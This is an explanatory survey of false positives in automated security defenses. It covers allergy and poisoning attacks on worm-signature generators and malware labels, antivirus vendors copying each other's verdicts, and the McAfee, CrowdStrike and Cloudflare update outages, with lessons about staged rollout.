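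### Signatures that block normal traffic

In most of the attacks described so far, the worm's author wants the signature to fail. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an attacker who instead wants the system to generate a signature for harmless content, so that it blocks its own users. The attacker only has to send traffic that the system will flag as suspicious, and needs neither a worm nor a working exploit. Chung and Mok call the system "an active agent" for denial of service. They named the attack after the allergic reaction, in which the body's defenses do the damage.

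According to a reader's summary on a security blog, *Paper 4* (2007) attributes the weakness to many systems using one method to decide that traffic is suspicious and another to write the signature. Autograph, for example, flags a computer for scanning the network and then adds every valid connection from that computer to the suspicious pool, whatever the connection contains. If those connections request a shop's price list, they all contain the list's address, and the resulting signature blocks customers from it. In the spam case, an attacker who wanted to suppress a competitor's bid had to write real spam, but here scanning is enough to get the traffic labeled suspicious, so its content can be entirely innocent.

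Testing each signature against known normal traffic before it goes live stops the crude form of the attack. Polygraph and Hamsa both do this with their innocuous pools. The address of a popular price list appears in thousands of recorded requests, so the system would reject that signature at once. Chung and Mok argued in 2007, in *Advanced Allergy Attacks: Does a Corpus Really Help?*, that the test doesn't stop the attack in general, because ordinary traffic has properties that defeat it.

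Web traffic changes over time, and attackers can exploit this. If an online shop opens a Christmas page on 1 December, requests for that page start on that day. An attacker who guesses the address in November can provoke a signature that blocks it, and the recorded traffic will contain no legitimate requests that reveal the error. Unrepresentative records can also cause errors when no attacker exploits them. In the Polygraph experiments, some signatures blocked normal web requests when many harmless requests had entered the suspicious pool. Newsome and colleagues suspected that their innocuous pool came from too small a site to show how common the blocked requests were.

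Normal traffic also consists of many kinds of request, each a small share of the total. Perdisci and colleagues set their copy of Polygraph to accept a signature if it matched no more than 1% of the innocuous pool. Thirty signatures that each matched a different 0.9% would all pass, and together they would block 27% of normal requests. The defender could set one limit for all signatures combined, but an attacker could then use up that limit with harmful signatures, and the system would have to refuse the next one, which might be for a real worm.

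An attacker can also poison the innocuous pool. Someone who sends harmless requests containing a worm's fixed strings, and gets them recorded as normal, can make the correct signature look as though it causes false positives. Polygraph's designers anticipated this and suggested using traffic about a month old, so that the attacker would have to wait a month between preparing the worm and releasing it. In *Paragraph* they describe a way around their own defense. An attacker can plant useless strings long before having any flaw to exploit, and later build those strings into the worm. Aging the pool also makes the problem of the Christmas page worse, because older traffic is a poorer guide to what users will send.

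### How many errors an attacker can force

Each of these attacks exploits a particular algorithm, so a better algorithm might escape them. But *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves a limit that applies to all algorithms of this type. In its model, the correct signature consists of n tokens that must all be present. For each token, the attacker creates look-alikes so that the algorithm has r equally plausible candidates, including the true one, which makes rⁿ possible signatures. The algorithm judges one flow at a time, learns the right answer after each judgment and can then revise its signature in any way.

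For any deterministic algorithm, some sequence of flows forces at least n·log₂ r mistakes. A flow can contain only half of the candidates for one token and every candidate for the others. If the algorithm lets the flow through, it misses an attack when the true token is in the half that was present. If it blocks the flow, it blocks harmless traffic when the true token is in the absent half. Either mistake only halves the candidates for one token. Because a deterministic algorithm's answers are predictable, some correct signature always makes all of them wrong. Choosing answers at random reduces the expected number of mistakes by at most half.

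With four tokens and 16 candidates for each, the minimum is 16 mistakes. This assumes the algorithm is free both to miss attacks and to block harmless flows, and a system that blocks traffic automatically does not have that freedom. If it may never block a harmless flow, the attacker can force n(r − 1) = 60 missed attacks. If it may never miss an attack, the attacker can force rⁿ − 1 = 65,535 wrong blocks. The second number is much larger because the algorithm learns less from a harmless flow than from an attack. Any token missing from a real attack cannot be part of the signature, whereas a harmless flow shows only that at least one of the true tokens is missing.

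In the model from *Paragraph*, 60 missed samples would correspond to about 58,000 infected machines out of a million. That is far fewer than 330,000, but more than ten times the damage Polygraph was designed to allow.

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows which algorithm and features the defender uses, but not the exact settings. Its other assumptions favor the defender. All labels are correct, the defender learns the right answer after every mistake, and the attacker cannot change the look-alikes midway. Under these conditions, an existing algorithm called Winnow makes at most about n(log r + log n) mistakes, so learning eventually succeeds. Venkataraman and colleagues warn that it may never succeed if the conditions fail.

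They also show that extracting patterns can work when a worm looks very little like normal traffic. The bound falls if no more than half of the signature's tokens ever appear together in harmless flows, and the system only has to be right about attacks and regularly occurring traffic. In the example, it falls from 16 to four for algorithms that add up weighted evidence, as Bayes signatures do. The attacker cannot easily change how much the worm differs from normal traffic, because that depends on the flaw and on what the server's users normally send.

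### Signatures derived from the vulnerability

All of these attacks work because the system treats a worm as a string of bytes. The worm's author can choose most of those bytes, but not the flaw that the worm exploits. Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, proposed deriving the signature from the vulnerable program instead of from the attack. A vulnerability signature is meant to match every input that exploits a given flaw, including variants that nobody has written yet. In the toy example, if the server reserves 64 characters for a note and a longer one overwrites the address next to it, the signature would be "a note longer than 64 characters". It doesn't include "zz#", and none of the worm's filler can get into it.

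COVERS, the system in *Fast and Automated Generation of Attack Signatures* by Liang and Sekar (2005), moves in this direction by watching attacks on a protected server and generating signatures that focus on the vulnerability. Its designers worried that the usual response to a detected break-in, killing and restarting the program, would itself take the service offline under repeated attack. A signature filters out later attacks before they reach the server. However, Venkataraman and colleagues list COVERS among the systems to which their theorem's bounds apply, because it still learns from properties of the attack that the attacker can manipulate.

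In Vigilante, a system by Costa and colleagues, machines warn each other about a worm without having to trust each other. They send self-certifying alerts, which identify the vulnerable program and the type of flaw and include the messages that exploit it, so any recipient can test the claim. The recipient keeps a copy of the program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. It alters the messages so that a successful takeover will call a harmless marker function, then sends them to the copy. If the marker function runs, the program is vulnerable; otherwise, the recipient discards the alert. The alert for the Slammer worm was only 457 bytes long, and checking an alert takes roughly as long as the worm would take to infect the machine.

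The recipient then replays the attack again and builds its own filter from every condition on the message that steered the program toward the takeover. The filter omits strings that never influence the program's path, so the useless strings from *Paragraph* have no effect. Costa and colleagues tested a prototype with Slammer, CodeRed and Blaster and reported that it could contain such worms without blocking harmless traffic.

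Vigilante does not need human review because a machine can check whether a reported attack is real, which is what a reviewer would most want to know. Decoys fail this check, as do harmless requests from suspicious senders. A false report from a compromised machine uses some of the recipient's computing time. The check is a much stronger safeguard than testing a signature against old traffic because it depends on the program's current behavior rather than past traffic.

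Most of the remaining weaknesses let attacks through. Some genuine alerts fail the test, for example when the program converts the attacker's data into another form before using it, or when the attack depends on the order in which the program happens to run its internal tasks. The filters can also be too narrow. The filter for Slammer matched only messages with a longer run of non-zero bytes than was needed to exploit the flaw, so it would have missed a shorter variant.

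Costa and colleagues dealt with narrow filters by adding a broader one. A message that matches neither filter goes straight to the program, and a message that matches the precise filter is dropped. A message that matches only the broad filter goes to a slow detector, which runs it under observation and decides whether to let it through. A mistaken match on the broad filter therefore delays a legitimate message but doesn't block it. If the broad filter were wrong often, an attacker could presumably slow the service down by sending messages that need the slow check.

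The claim that the precise filters have no false positives also holds only for the program state in which the machine made the filter. A program's state changes as it runs, so a matching message that would exploit the flaw in that state might be harmless in another. The recipient suspends the vulnerable program while it builds the filter. This is sensible when the alternative is infection, but it lets anyone with a working exploit briefly interrupt the program on every machine that verifies the alert.

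Attackers can also try to bury the real alert under false ones. Vigilante's machines do not forward alerts they cannot verify, and they limit how many they will check from each neighbor. Each machine needs a certificate to join the network, which keeps an attacker from creating thousands of fake neighbors. These measures slow a flood, but Costa and colleagues concede that an attacker who controls several of a machine's neighbors can still delay its checks in proportion to their number.

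The largest restriction is the kind of attack that can be reported this way. A worm that takes over a program produces an event that a machine can recognize, but spam does not, nor does a flood of ordinary-looking requests that overwhelms a server without exploiting any flaw. Researchers have kept the older method for floods. Afek, Bremler-Barr and Landau Feibish (2019) describe a tool that extracts strings common in traffic captured during an attack and uncommon in peacetime traffic. The tool again compares two pools of traffic, and the attacker writes much of the attack pool.

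## Antivirus detections copied from shared malware samples

Antivirus companies learn about new attacks partly from their competitors. They exchange samples of malicious software (malware), license each other's scanning engines and look up each other's verdicts. This helps them respond faster, but it also lets one company's wrong verdict reach the customers of many others.

### Microsoft's pipeline and its risks

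*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), presented at the industry's Virus Bulletin conference, describes how Microsoft produced its antivirus signatures. Microsoft had automated the work because there was so much malware and each piece circulated only briefly.

Microsoft receives files from other security companies and from customers. Its system runs each file, examines its contents, compares it with human-written patterns, and records other vendors' verdicts. An automatic classifier combines these results with the file's reputation, which depends partly on telemetry, the data that installed copies of the antivirus program send back. The classifier then labels the file and assigns it to a malware family.

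Next, the system generates whichever type of signature fits best. A static signature identifies one file, while a proactive signature also covers related files. After validation, Microsoft sends the signature to customers and monitors telemetry for false positives. People write some of the patterns, but Batchelder and Jia showed no step where a person approves a signature.

They listed nine risks to the system, with a safeguard for each:

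| Risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| An attack on the network stops samples and telemetry from arriving | Protection for the collection network |
| Too much work delays new signatures | Systems that can add capacity |
| A sample exploits a flaw in the analysis tools and crashes or infects them | Running samples in isolation, with limits on resources |
| Old data makes detection less effective | More weight for recent samples, and curated sample sets |
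| An outage stops the system | Copies in several regions |
| A signature causes false positives | Validation of signatures, large lists of clean files, live monitoring |
| Malware infects the company's own machines | Isolation and monitoring |
| Malware leaks out of the laboratory | Sharing agreements, disconnected networks, physical security |
| Customers' personal information leaks | Removal of personal data, and audits |

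Most of these safeguards protect the system itself and do little against deceptive samples or telemetry. An attacker can send fake samples to learn how the system works, including which vendors' verdicts it relies on. Fake telemetry can give a file a false reputation. A crafted sample can also lead the system to write a signature that matches legitimate software, possibly a program chosen by the attacker. Batchelder and Jia had no standard safeguards to offer against these risks, but they described what Microsoft changed after such an attack succeeded.

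### The attack of March 2013

On 6 March 2013, someone sent Microsoft's systems hundreds of clean files containing fragments of the detection patterns that Microsoft and other vendors used. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson service program and a small utility as malware. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

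The system took the altered files for disguised malware and wrote a proactive signature based on code from the original clean file, so the signature also matched clean software. A partner company that had copied a signature also had a false positive. This was an allergy attack like those on worm signatures, but it affected a commercial product with a very large number of users.

Microsoft's tests against known clean files did not prevent the error. Boris Sharov, head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that no vendor can gather every clean file in the world.

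From late April, someone also sent about 2,000 junk files that exploited a different weakness. Microsoft's static signatures relied on a short checksum, which different files can share. A signature written for a junk file could therefore match an innocent program, and this almost caused another false positive. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the senders were still looking for weaknesses. They warned that a future attacker could use the results of these tests to make a vendor block a particular company's software. They searched three months of records for signs that this had already happened and found six suspicious events, but nothing conclusive.

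Microsoft tightened its static signatures by also requiring a match on a much longer fingerprint. It began to detect crafted clean files automatically and to allow only static signatures for them. If the system still labels such a file as malware, the signature should block only the altered copy and leave the genuine program running. Microsoft also monitored its telemetry for anomalies and wanted companies to state the origin of the samples they share. Statements of origin depend on honest suppliers, while the limit on signatures reduces the damage even if a false sample gets through.

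### How vendors copied one another

VirusTotal is a website that scans an uploaded file with dozens of antivirus products and shares the results with their makers. When only some products flag a file, VirusTotal can send it to the makers of the others. A company short of time may add a detection without checking the file. The next company then sees one more company calling the file malicious, although nobody has produced new evidence. If the first company later withdraws its detection, the copies stay until each of the other companies withdraws its own.

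Copying also makes agreement between vendors less reliable as evidence. Suppose 20 vendors judge files independently, and each wrongly flags 1% of unusual-looking clean files. Three or more vendors will then flag the same file for about one in 1,000 of these files. If two of the vendors copy a third, the rate rises to about one in 100, because each mistake by the copied vendor produces three detections.

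Kaspersky demonstrated the problem publicly in early 2010. According to Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, the company created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them to its own product and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. After ten days, up to 14 other companies' products flagged the ten files. Kaspersky was repeating an earlier test by a German computer magazine, which had asked it to add a false detection for one clean file. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged that file.

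Kaspersky mainly blamed the magazines that tested antivirus products. Some tests used hundreds of thousands of samples, far more than the testers could check, so they relied on several scanners' verdicts to decide which files were malicious. A vendor could lose points for correctly ignoring a clean file. Copying verdicts therefore improved a company's test results. Kaspersky admitted that other vendors had sometimes influenced which files its own product flagged.

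The experiment did not show how much of the agreement came from copying. The slow spread of detections suggests that copying was common, but Kaspersky itself thought that some detections came from aggressive heuristics, which are rules that flag files for looking suspicious. Kaspersky gave no results for the ten files without fake detections, which would have helped to separate the two causes. Its rival ESET noted in its blog WeLiveSecurity (2010) that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. At least one product had called them "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner. ESET also reported that at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same tools, so the fake detections may have led to bad general rules in some scanners.

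Kaspersky and ESET then published a joint statement, *Cascading false positives*, on Securelist. They agreed that scanning a file with several products is useful at the start of an analysis but cannot replace checking the file.

Other companies had similar experiences. Dr.Web slightly modified some clean files, sent them to a testing laboratory and told it they were harmless. Sharov said that seven products flagged the files at first and half of all products did a week later. In 2010, Panda Security published a harmless file that it had set its own servers to flag, so that customers could test their connection. It cited the file as evidence that no vendor, including Kaspersky, was immune to the problem.

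Trusting a competitor's verdict can be reasonable, since no vendor can study every new file by hand. Kurt Wismer, commenting on the KrebsOnSecurity article, argued that samples from other vendors are the least likely to be wrong, and that companies working together should divide the labor instead of repeating it. That is true on average, but an attacker who knows which verdicts a company trusts can concentrate on making them wrong.

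### The allegations against Kaspersky

On 14 August 2015, Reuters reported that two unnamed former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of sabotaging its rivals. They alleged that Kaspersky had assigned researchers to study competitors' software and find ways to make it flag important legitimate files. They said Kaspersky's engineers inserted malicious code into common programs and sent the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rivals would also flag the originals.

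The two sources said the campaign lasted more than ten years, peaked between 2009 and 2013, and had targets including Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They said the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals for copying his software. They would not describe any particular attack in detail.

Executives at the alleged targets had already told Reuters that someone was trying to cause false positives. Batchelder described the printer incident and said that Microsoft later found thousands of altered files. He told his staff not to look for the culprit. Avast found many doctored network drivers, and its chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, suspected that malware writers were playing a prank on the industry. AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, described waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, ending in early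 2013.

These accounts are good evidence that the attacks took place, but none of them identifies the attacker. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Kaspersky's 2010 experiment shows that the company knew how verdicts spread and resented the copying, but it ran the experiment openly, with harmless files.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied running a secret campaign against competitors and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It also told Reuters that in November 2012 an unknown party had manipulated Kaspersky's own product into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform. Eugene Kaspersky said the attacker's identity remained a mystery, according to bit-tech's *Eugene Kaspersky denies sabotaging rivals' software* (2015). When Reuters followed up with emails from anonymous sources, Kaspersky Lab replied on 28 August that the emails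 might not be genuine and repeated its denial.

Sharov also doubted the allegation and said that a vendor that analyzes every file itself can never be fooled this way. The Microsoft case is evidence against that argument, since Microsoft's system analyzed the files and still misclassified them.

### McAfee's faulty update of 2010

Antivirus companies can cause the same kind of damage without any attacker. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released an update to detect malware that attacks Windows system files. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the update wrongly flagged svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run its services. The antivirus program then blocked or removed the file, and many computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections.

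About a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients without traumas, according to CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem*, and Kentucky's state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. Technicians could not remotely fix computers stuck in the restart cycle, so they had to repair them one at a time.

McAfee's researchers had written the detection, so automatic signature generation did not cause the failure. A company spokesperson initially said the update had "passed our quality testing" (Prince, *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*, 2010). McAfee later said a recent change to its test environment had let the faulty update through.

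According to *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), a customer's notes from a talk by a McAfee engineer, a colleague of the engineer had changed the test environment to match the computers of a government defense customer, and nobody changed it back. As a result, the tests missed the fault on Windows XP Service Pack 3. This account is second-hand, but it fits the company's own. The engineer also said that McAfee had no quick way to withdraw an update once the file was on its many distribution servers.

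McAfee first estimated that the update had affected less than 0.5% of its business accounts. After customers objected, the company changed the figure to "a small percentage", CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap* reported. One customer wrote that an entire organization of 30,000 people had lost its network connection for the day.

A percentage of accounts is a poor guide to the number of computers affected, since one account can cover thousands of them. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentioned guesses of up to 300,000 machines and an estimate of 30 minutes to repair each one. At that rate, repairing 300,000 machines would take 150,000 hours. McAfee offered to reimburse reasonable repair costs, and RTTNews reported that the incident reduced its revenue for the quarter by about $6.1 million.

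The company promised more testing and a list of critical system files that its cloud service would protect from false detections. Such a list is easy to compile and would have prevented this accident, because svchost.exe is one of the best-known files in Windows, but it would have helped the owners of the Brother printers much less in 2013.

### How vendors weigh shared verdicts now

Security executives told Reuters that by 2015 false positives had become much less of a problem, partly because companies were less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it. In its slides for the 2018 Black Hat security conference, Microsoft still cited the 2013 attacks and recommended combining several machine-learning models, as Gmail does.

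Product tests now penalize vendors for flagging clean files. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) checks products against an independent set of clean files and treats false-alarm tests as seriously as malware tests. This gives vendors a reason not to copy doubtful verdicts, which the tests Kaspersky criticized did not provide.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight each antivirus company gives to other companies' verdicts, but researchers who build malware collections face the same choice and publish their rules. Many count a file as malicious if at least a set number of VirusTotal scanners flag it. *MH-1M* (2025), a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, compares thresholds from one scanner to eight and finds that a higher threshold makes the labels more reliable but misses much more malware.

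Counting scanners also gives too much weight to products that are not independent. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that assigns malware samples to families, counts products known to be related as one vote when they agree. In the earlier example with 20 vendors, the original and its two copies would count once if their relationship were known. *ClarAVy* warns that some of the links between products are still poorly understood.

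Neither rule stops an attacker who can get unrelated products to flag the same harmless file. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, altered harmless Android apps so that an average of 20 scanners flagged them, far more than most minimums require. They then trained malware detectors on data that included such apps. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the detectors' performance by 15% at settings that allow few false positives. Poisoning only 0.015% of the data, or about six apps out of 40,000, was enough to make a detector flag one chosen harmless app.

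Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, extended this to Windows-style executable files and to errors in both directions. They made small changes to malware and to harmless programs until all 13 antivirus engines in their test gave the wrong verdict. Eight detectors trained on the altered files then misclassified on average 92% of the 60 original files the team targeted, half of them malware and half harmless. The poisoning rate was 0.06% for each target, and the detectors' accuracy on other files hardly changed. The strongest of six defenses reduced the attack's success rate only to 82%.

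In a separate test on the real VirusTotal, altered harmless programs received enough malicious verdicts to pass the usual minimums for labeling a program malicious. Altered malware received far fewer malicious verdicts than before, but Yang and colleagues describe this only as a potential risk. Both teams studied detectors that learn from public labels, and Lan and colleagues do not assume that antivirus companies retrain their main products this way. A company that does use such labels can reduce the risk by running a sample and watching what it does, since the apps that Lan and colleagues altered did nothing harmful when they ran.

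## Emergency security rules sent to every machine at once

McAfee's faulty 2010 update was hard to contain partly because it reached customers' computers faster than the company could withdraw it. Delivery is now much faster. Cloudflare, whose network filters attacks out of the traffic between websites and their visitors, can change a setting on all its servers within seconds. CrowdStrike sends new detection rules every day to computers running its Falcon sensor, a program that watches for signs of attack. Between 2019 and 2025, security work at these two companies caused four large outages. None involved an attacker, and both companies published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

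### Why security updates skipped staged release

*Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how Cloudflare released ordinary software at the time. After a reviewer approved the code, automated tests ran, and a manager or technical lead approved the release, the new version went to a site that only Cloudflare's employees used. It then went to a small group of non-paying customers, then to three sites with mixed traffic, and finally to the whole network. This kind of release, in which an update goes to a small share of machines first and spreads only if nothing breaks, is called a staged rollout, and Cloudflare's took hours or days. Firewall rules also needed an approved change and passing tests, but they then went to every server at once.

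Cloudflare made this exception for speed. Soon after a software flaw becomes public, someone often publishes a proof of concept, an input that demonstrates the flaw, so that administrators can test their systems. Attackers can use it too. In May 2019, Cloudflare sent out a rule against a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and saw a large spike in attempts to exploit it shortly after the flaw was announced. A rule held in staged release for two days might have arrived after the attacks began. CrowdStrike (2024) also defends frequent updates as the way security products adapt to new threats.

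Both companies also treated these updates as settings rather than software. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that a rule file "is not code or a kernel driver". CrowdStrike released new sensor versions in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did not release rule files in stages. Cloudflare delivered firewall rules through the same system as customers' own settings, which customers expected to take effect worldwide within seconds.

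The distinction between settings and software gives less protection than it appears to. A rule determines which parts of a program run and on what input, so a new rule can trigger a fault that has been in the program for months or years. This happened in all four outages.

### Cloudflare's firewall rule of July 2019

On 2 July 2019, Cloudflare updated its rules against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in its visitors' browsers. An engineer wrote the new rule, a reviewer approved it, and it passed the automated tests. It went live at 13:42 UTC. The first alarm sounded three minutes later, and Cloudflare soon lost about 80% of its traffic. Visitors to any site on its network saw error pages.

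The rule contained a badly written regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text. The harmful part amounted to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The matching program first assigns as much text as it can to the first "anything", then tries other ways of dividing the text when the rest of the pattern fails to match. Graham-Cumming counted the steps this simplified pattern takes and found 23 for a text with one character after the equals sign, 33 for two, 45 for three and 555 for twenty. These counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, so a text with 1,000 characters after the equals sign would take about a million steps. The real rule used up the processing capacity of every machine that handled web traffic.

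The tests ran a large collection of requests through the firewall to check that it blocked attacks and let harmless requests pass, but they did not measure processor time. A few weeks earlier, engineers rewriting the firewall to use less processor time had mistakenly removed its limit on how long a pattern could run.

Cloudflare had planned to run the rule in "simulate" mode, which checks live traffic without blocking any of it. Cisco's shadow mode for jailbreak defenses works much the same way. This approach keeps false positives from harming anyone, but each server has to run the rule, so one that is too slow still causes damage.

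At 14:02, someone proposed switching off the firewall worldwide. Engineers could not log in to the control panel because the login system ran on the failing network, and some had lost their credentials because they seldom used the panel. They used a rarely practiced bypass and switched the firewall off at 14:07. Traffic was back to normal two minutes later, 27 minutes after the rule went live. Customers went without the firewall for 45 minutes, until 14:52, while the team tested a fix in one city, but Cloudflare's other protections kept working.

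Cloudflare restored the time limit, inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules by hand, and planned to adopt a pattern-matching program with a guaranteed limit on running time. It also decided to release firewall rules in stages, except when responding to active attacks. Graham-Cumming listed the old procedure among the causes because it had let a non-emergency rule go to every machine at once.

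### CrowdStrike's Channel File 291

CrowdStrike's sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and loads early when a computer starts to catch malware that also loads early. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor version that could detect attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. For this feature, a definition file listed the fields that a rule could test, CrowdStrike's detection engineers entered a condition for each field, and the sensor supplied values from the computer to check against those conditions. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch between the 21 fields in the definition file and the 20 values the sensor supplied.

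For almost five months the mismatch did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules in Channel File 291, and one of them set a specific condition on the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, read past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

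The 12 automated test cases and the stress test in March missed the mismatch because their rules accepted any value in the 21st field. The Content Validator, a program that checked each new rule before release, relied on the definition file and so was built to expect 21 values from the sensor. It therefore passed a rule that used all 21 fields. CrowdStrike did not run the new rules on a working sensor before release. It relied on the stress test, the validator, and the success of four earlier rules. The Stack, a technology news site, concluded that the validator had approved the rules. Neither of CrowdStrike's accounts mentions a person who approved them.

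CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 and withdrew it at 05:27. Tokar (2026), in *The 21st Field*, points out that the outage lasted longer than this 78-minute delivery window, because withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level in the week before the update, a gap close to the normal weekly variation.

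Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines but, as Tokar notes, a large share of those that run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals canceled surgeries, and the outage disrupted emergency call systems. At a congressional hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

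CrowdStrike wanted the rules to collect data on possible new attack techniques, not to block a live attack, so a few hours' delay would probably have done little harm. Some customers had chosen to stay on older sensor versions for stability, but that setting did not apply to rule files, so it did not protect them if their version had the new feature.

CrowdStrike made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and corrected the number of values it supplied. New rules now go through their own tests, then to successively larger groups of computers, with a waiting period between groups. Customers can choose whether to receive updates early or late, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). This choice protects cautious customers only as long as enough others agree to go first. CrowdStrike was still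 releasing 10 to 12 content updates a day in September 2024, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024).

### Cloudflare's bot-detection file

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 began with an automatically generated update. Cloudflare's bot-detection system scores every web request by how likely it is to come from a program, and website owners can use the score to block bots. The machine-learning model behind the score needs a list of the traits, or features, to consider. A program rebuilt this list every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the system could keep up with new bots. Nobody individually approved the 288 files this produced each day.

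At 11:05, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database that the program used to build the list. The program's query listed the columns of a table without specifying the database. Under the new permissions, the query also returned columns from an underlying copy of the table in a second database, so many features appeared twice in the results.

The bot-detection software had reserved memory for at most 200 features, and it failed when the new file exceeded that limit because it had no other way to handle the error. The software normally used about 60 features, so the file would have had to more than triple to exceed 200. Cloudflare (2025) writes that the file doubled in size and doesn't fully explain the difference.

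The effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software, or proxy, a customer was using. On the new proxy, visitors saw error pages. On the old one, pages loaded, but every request received a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots would have blocked large numbers of legitimate visitors. Of the four outages, only this one produced false positives in the strict sense. In the others, the defense broke the service without flagging any particular request or file as an attack.

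It took Cloudflare almost three hours to find and replace the bad file. The company was introducing the new permissions gradually across its database servers, so the program made a bad file only when its query reached a server that already had them. The network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files alternated. Engineers suspected an attack, especially after Cloudflare's status page, which another provider hosted, went down at the same time by coincidence. They stopped the program at 14:24 and had an old, correct file running worldwide by 14:30. All services were working again at 17:06.

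The database change had gone out in stages, as good practice requires, but the file built from the database still went everywhere at once. The staging therefore did not contain the failure, and it made the fault harder to recognize.

### Cloudflare's protection against the React flaw

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. TechInformed (2025) reported that the flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and that the React team gave it the highest severity score, 10.0. To check for attacks, Cloudflare's firewall had to hold up to 1 megabyte of each request in memory instead of 128 kilobytes. Engineers released this change gradually.

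During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. The tool did not affect customer traffic and they did not need it at the time, so on 5 December they turned it off through a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds.

The tool used one set of firewall rules to call a set of test rules. Engineers disabled it with a kill switch, a control for quickly turning off a misbehaving rule. They followed the standard procedure and had used the kill switch before, but never on a rule that calls other rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the test rules, then failed when it tried to read their results, which did not exist. Cloudflare (2025) describes this as a simple coding error that had gone unnoticed for many years.

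The change went live at 08:47 and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and service was back to normal at 09:12, 25 minutes after the change. The outage affected only customers who used both the old proxy and a standard set of Cloudflare's firewall rules, but they accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

After the November outage, Cloudflare had promised to prevent a single update from causing such widespread damage. It thought the planned safeguards would have helped in December, but it had not finished them. It then stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them.

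### Would approval have prevented the outages?

A person was involved in writing or approving the update in at least three of the four cases:

| Update | Who wrote it | Who or what approved it | Time until the company reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule, July 2019 | An engineer | A reviewer, followed by automated tests | 27 minutes |
| Channel File 291, July 2024 | Detection engineers | A validation program; no human approval reported | 78 minutes, but crashed computers stayed down |
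| Bot-detection file, November 2025 | A program | Nobody | About 3 hours |
| Switching off the test tool, December 2025 | Engineers made the change | Engineers followed a standard procedure; no separate approval reported | 25 minutes |

A reviewer approved the 2019 rule, which shows that human approval can fail. A reviewer checking for that specific kind of fault might have done better, as Cloudflare's engineers did when they later searched all the existing rules for it. In the CrowdStrike case, a reviewer would have seen a reasonable condition in a field that the definition file allowed, because the fault was in sensor code from months earlier. A person made the December decision, and to foresee the failure, that engineer would have needed to know about an old bug in a part of the proxy that no one was changing.

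The November file is the strongest argument for adding a check, but a person would be poorly suited to doing it because their attention may lapse. Someone comparing each file with the previous one might have noticed that it had grown, but a program can compare sizes every five minutes. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare promises to check files its own systems generate as strictly as it checks user input.

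Gradual release would have limited all four failures, because each bad update caused obvious trouble within minutes on machines doing ordinary work. If Channel File 291 had first gone to 1% of the computers it reached, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. That would still have been a serious accident, and starting with a smaller group of CrowdStrike's own computers would have been better. But even the 1% release would have reduced the harm without anyone needing to understand the fault in advance.

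The argument for speed also applies poorly to these updates. The 2019 rule was a minor change that would not have blocked anything, and the 2024 CrowdStrike update was meant to gather data. The November file was one of hundreds of routine replacements. In December, Cloudflare released the urgent part of the work gradually, but took down its network by turning off a tool that nobody needed. Companies with a fast channel for emergencies tend to use it for everything else too, because it is convenient and usually works.

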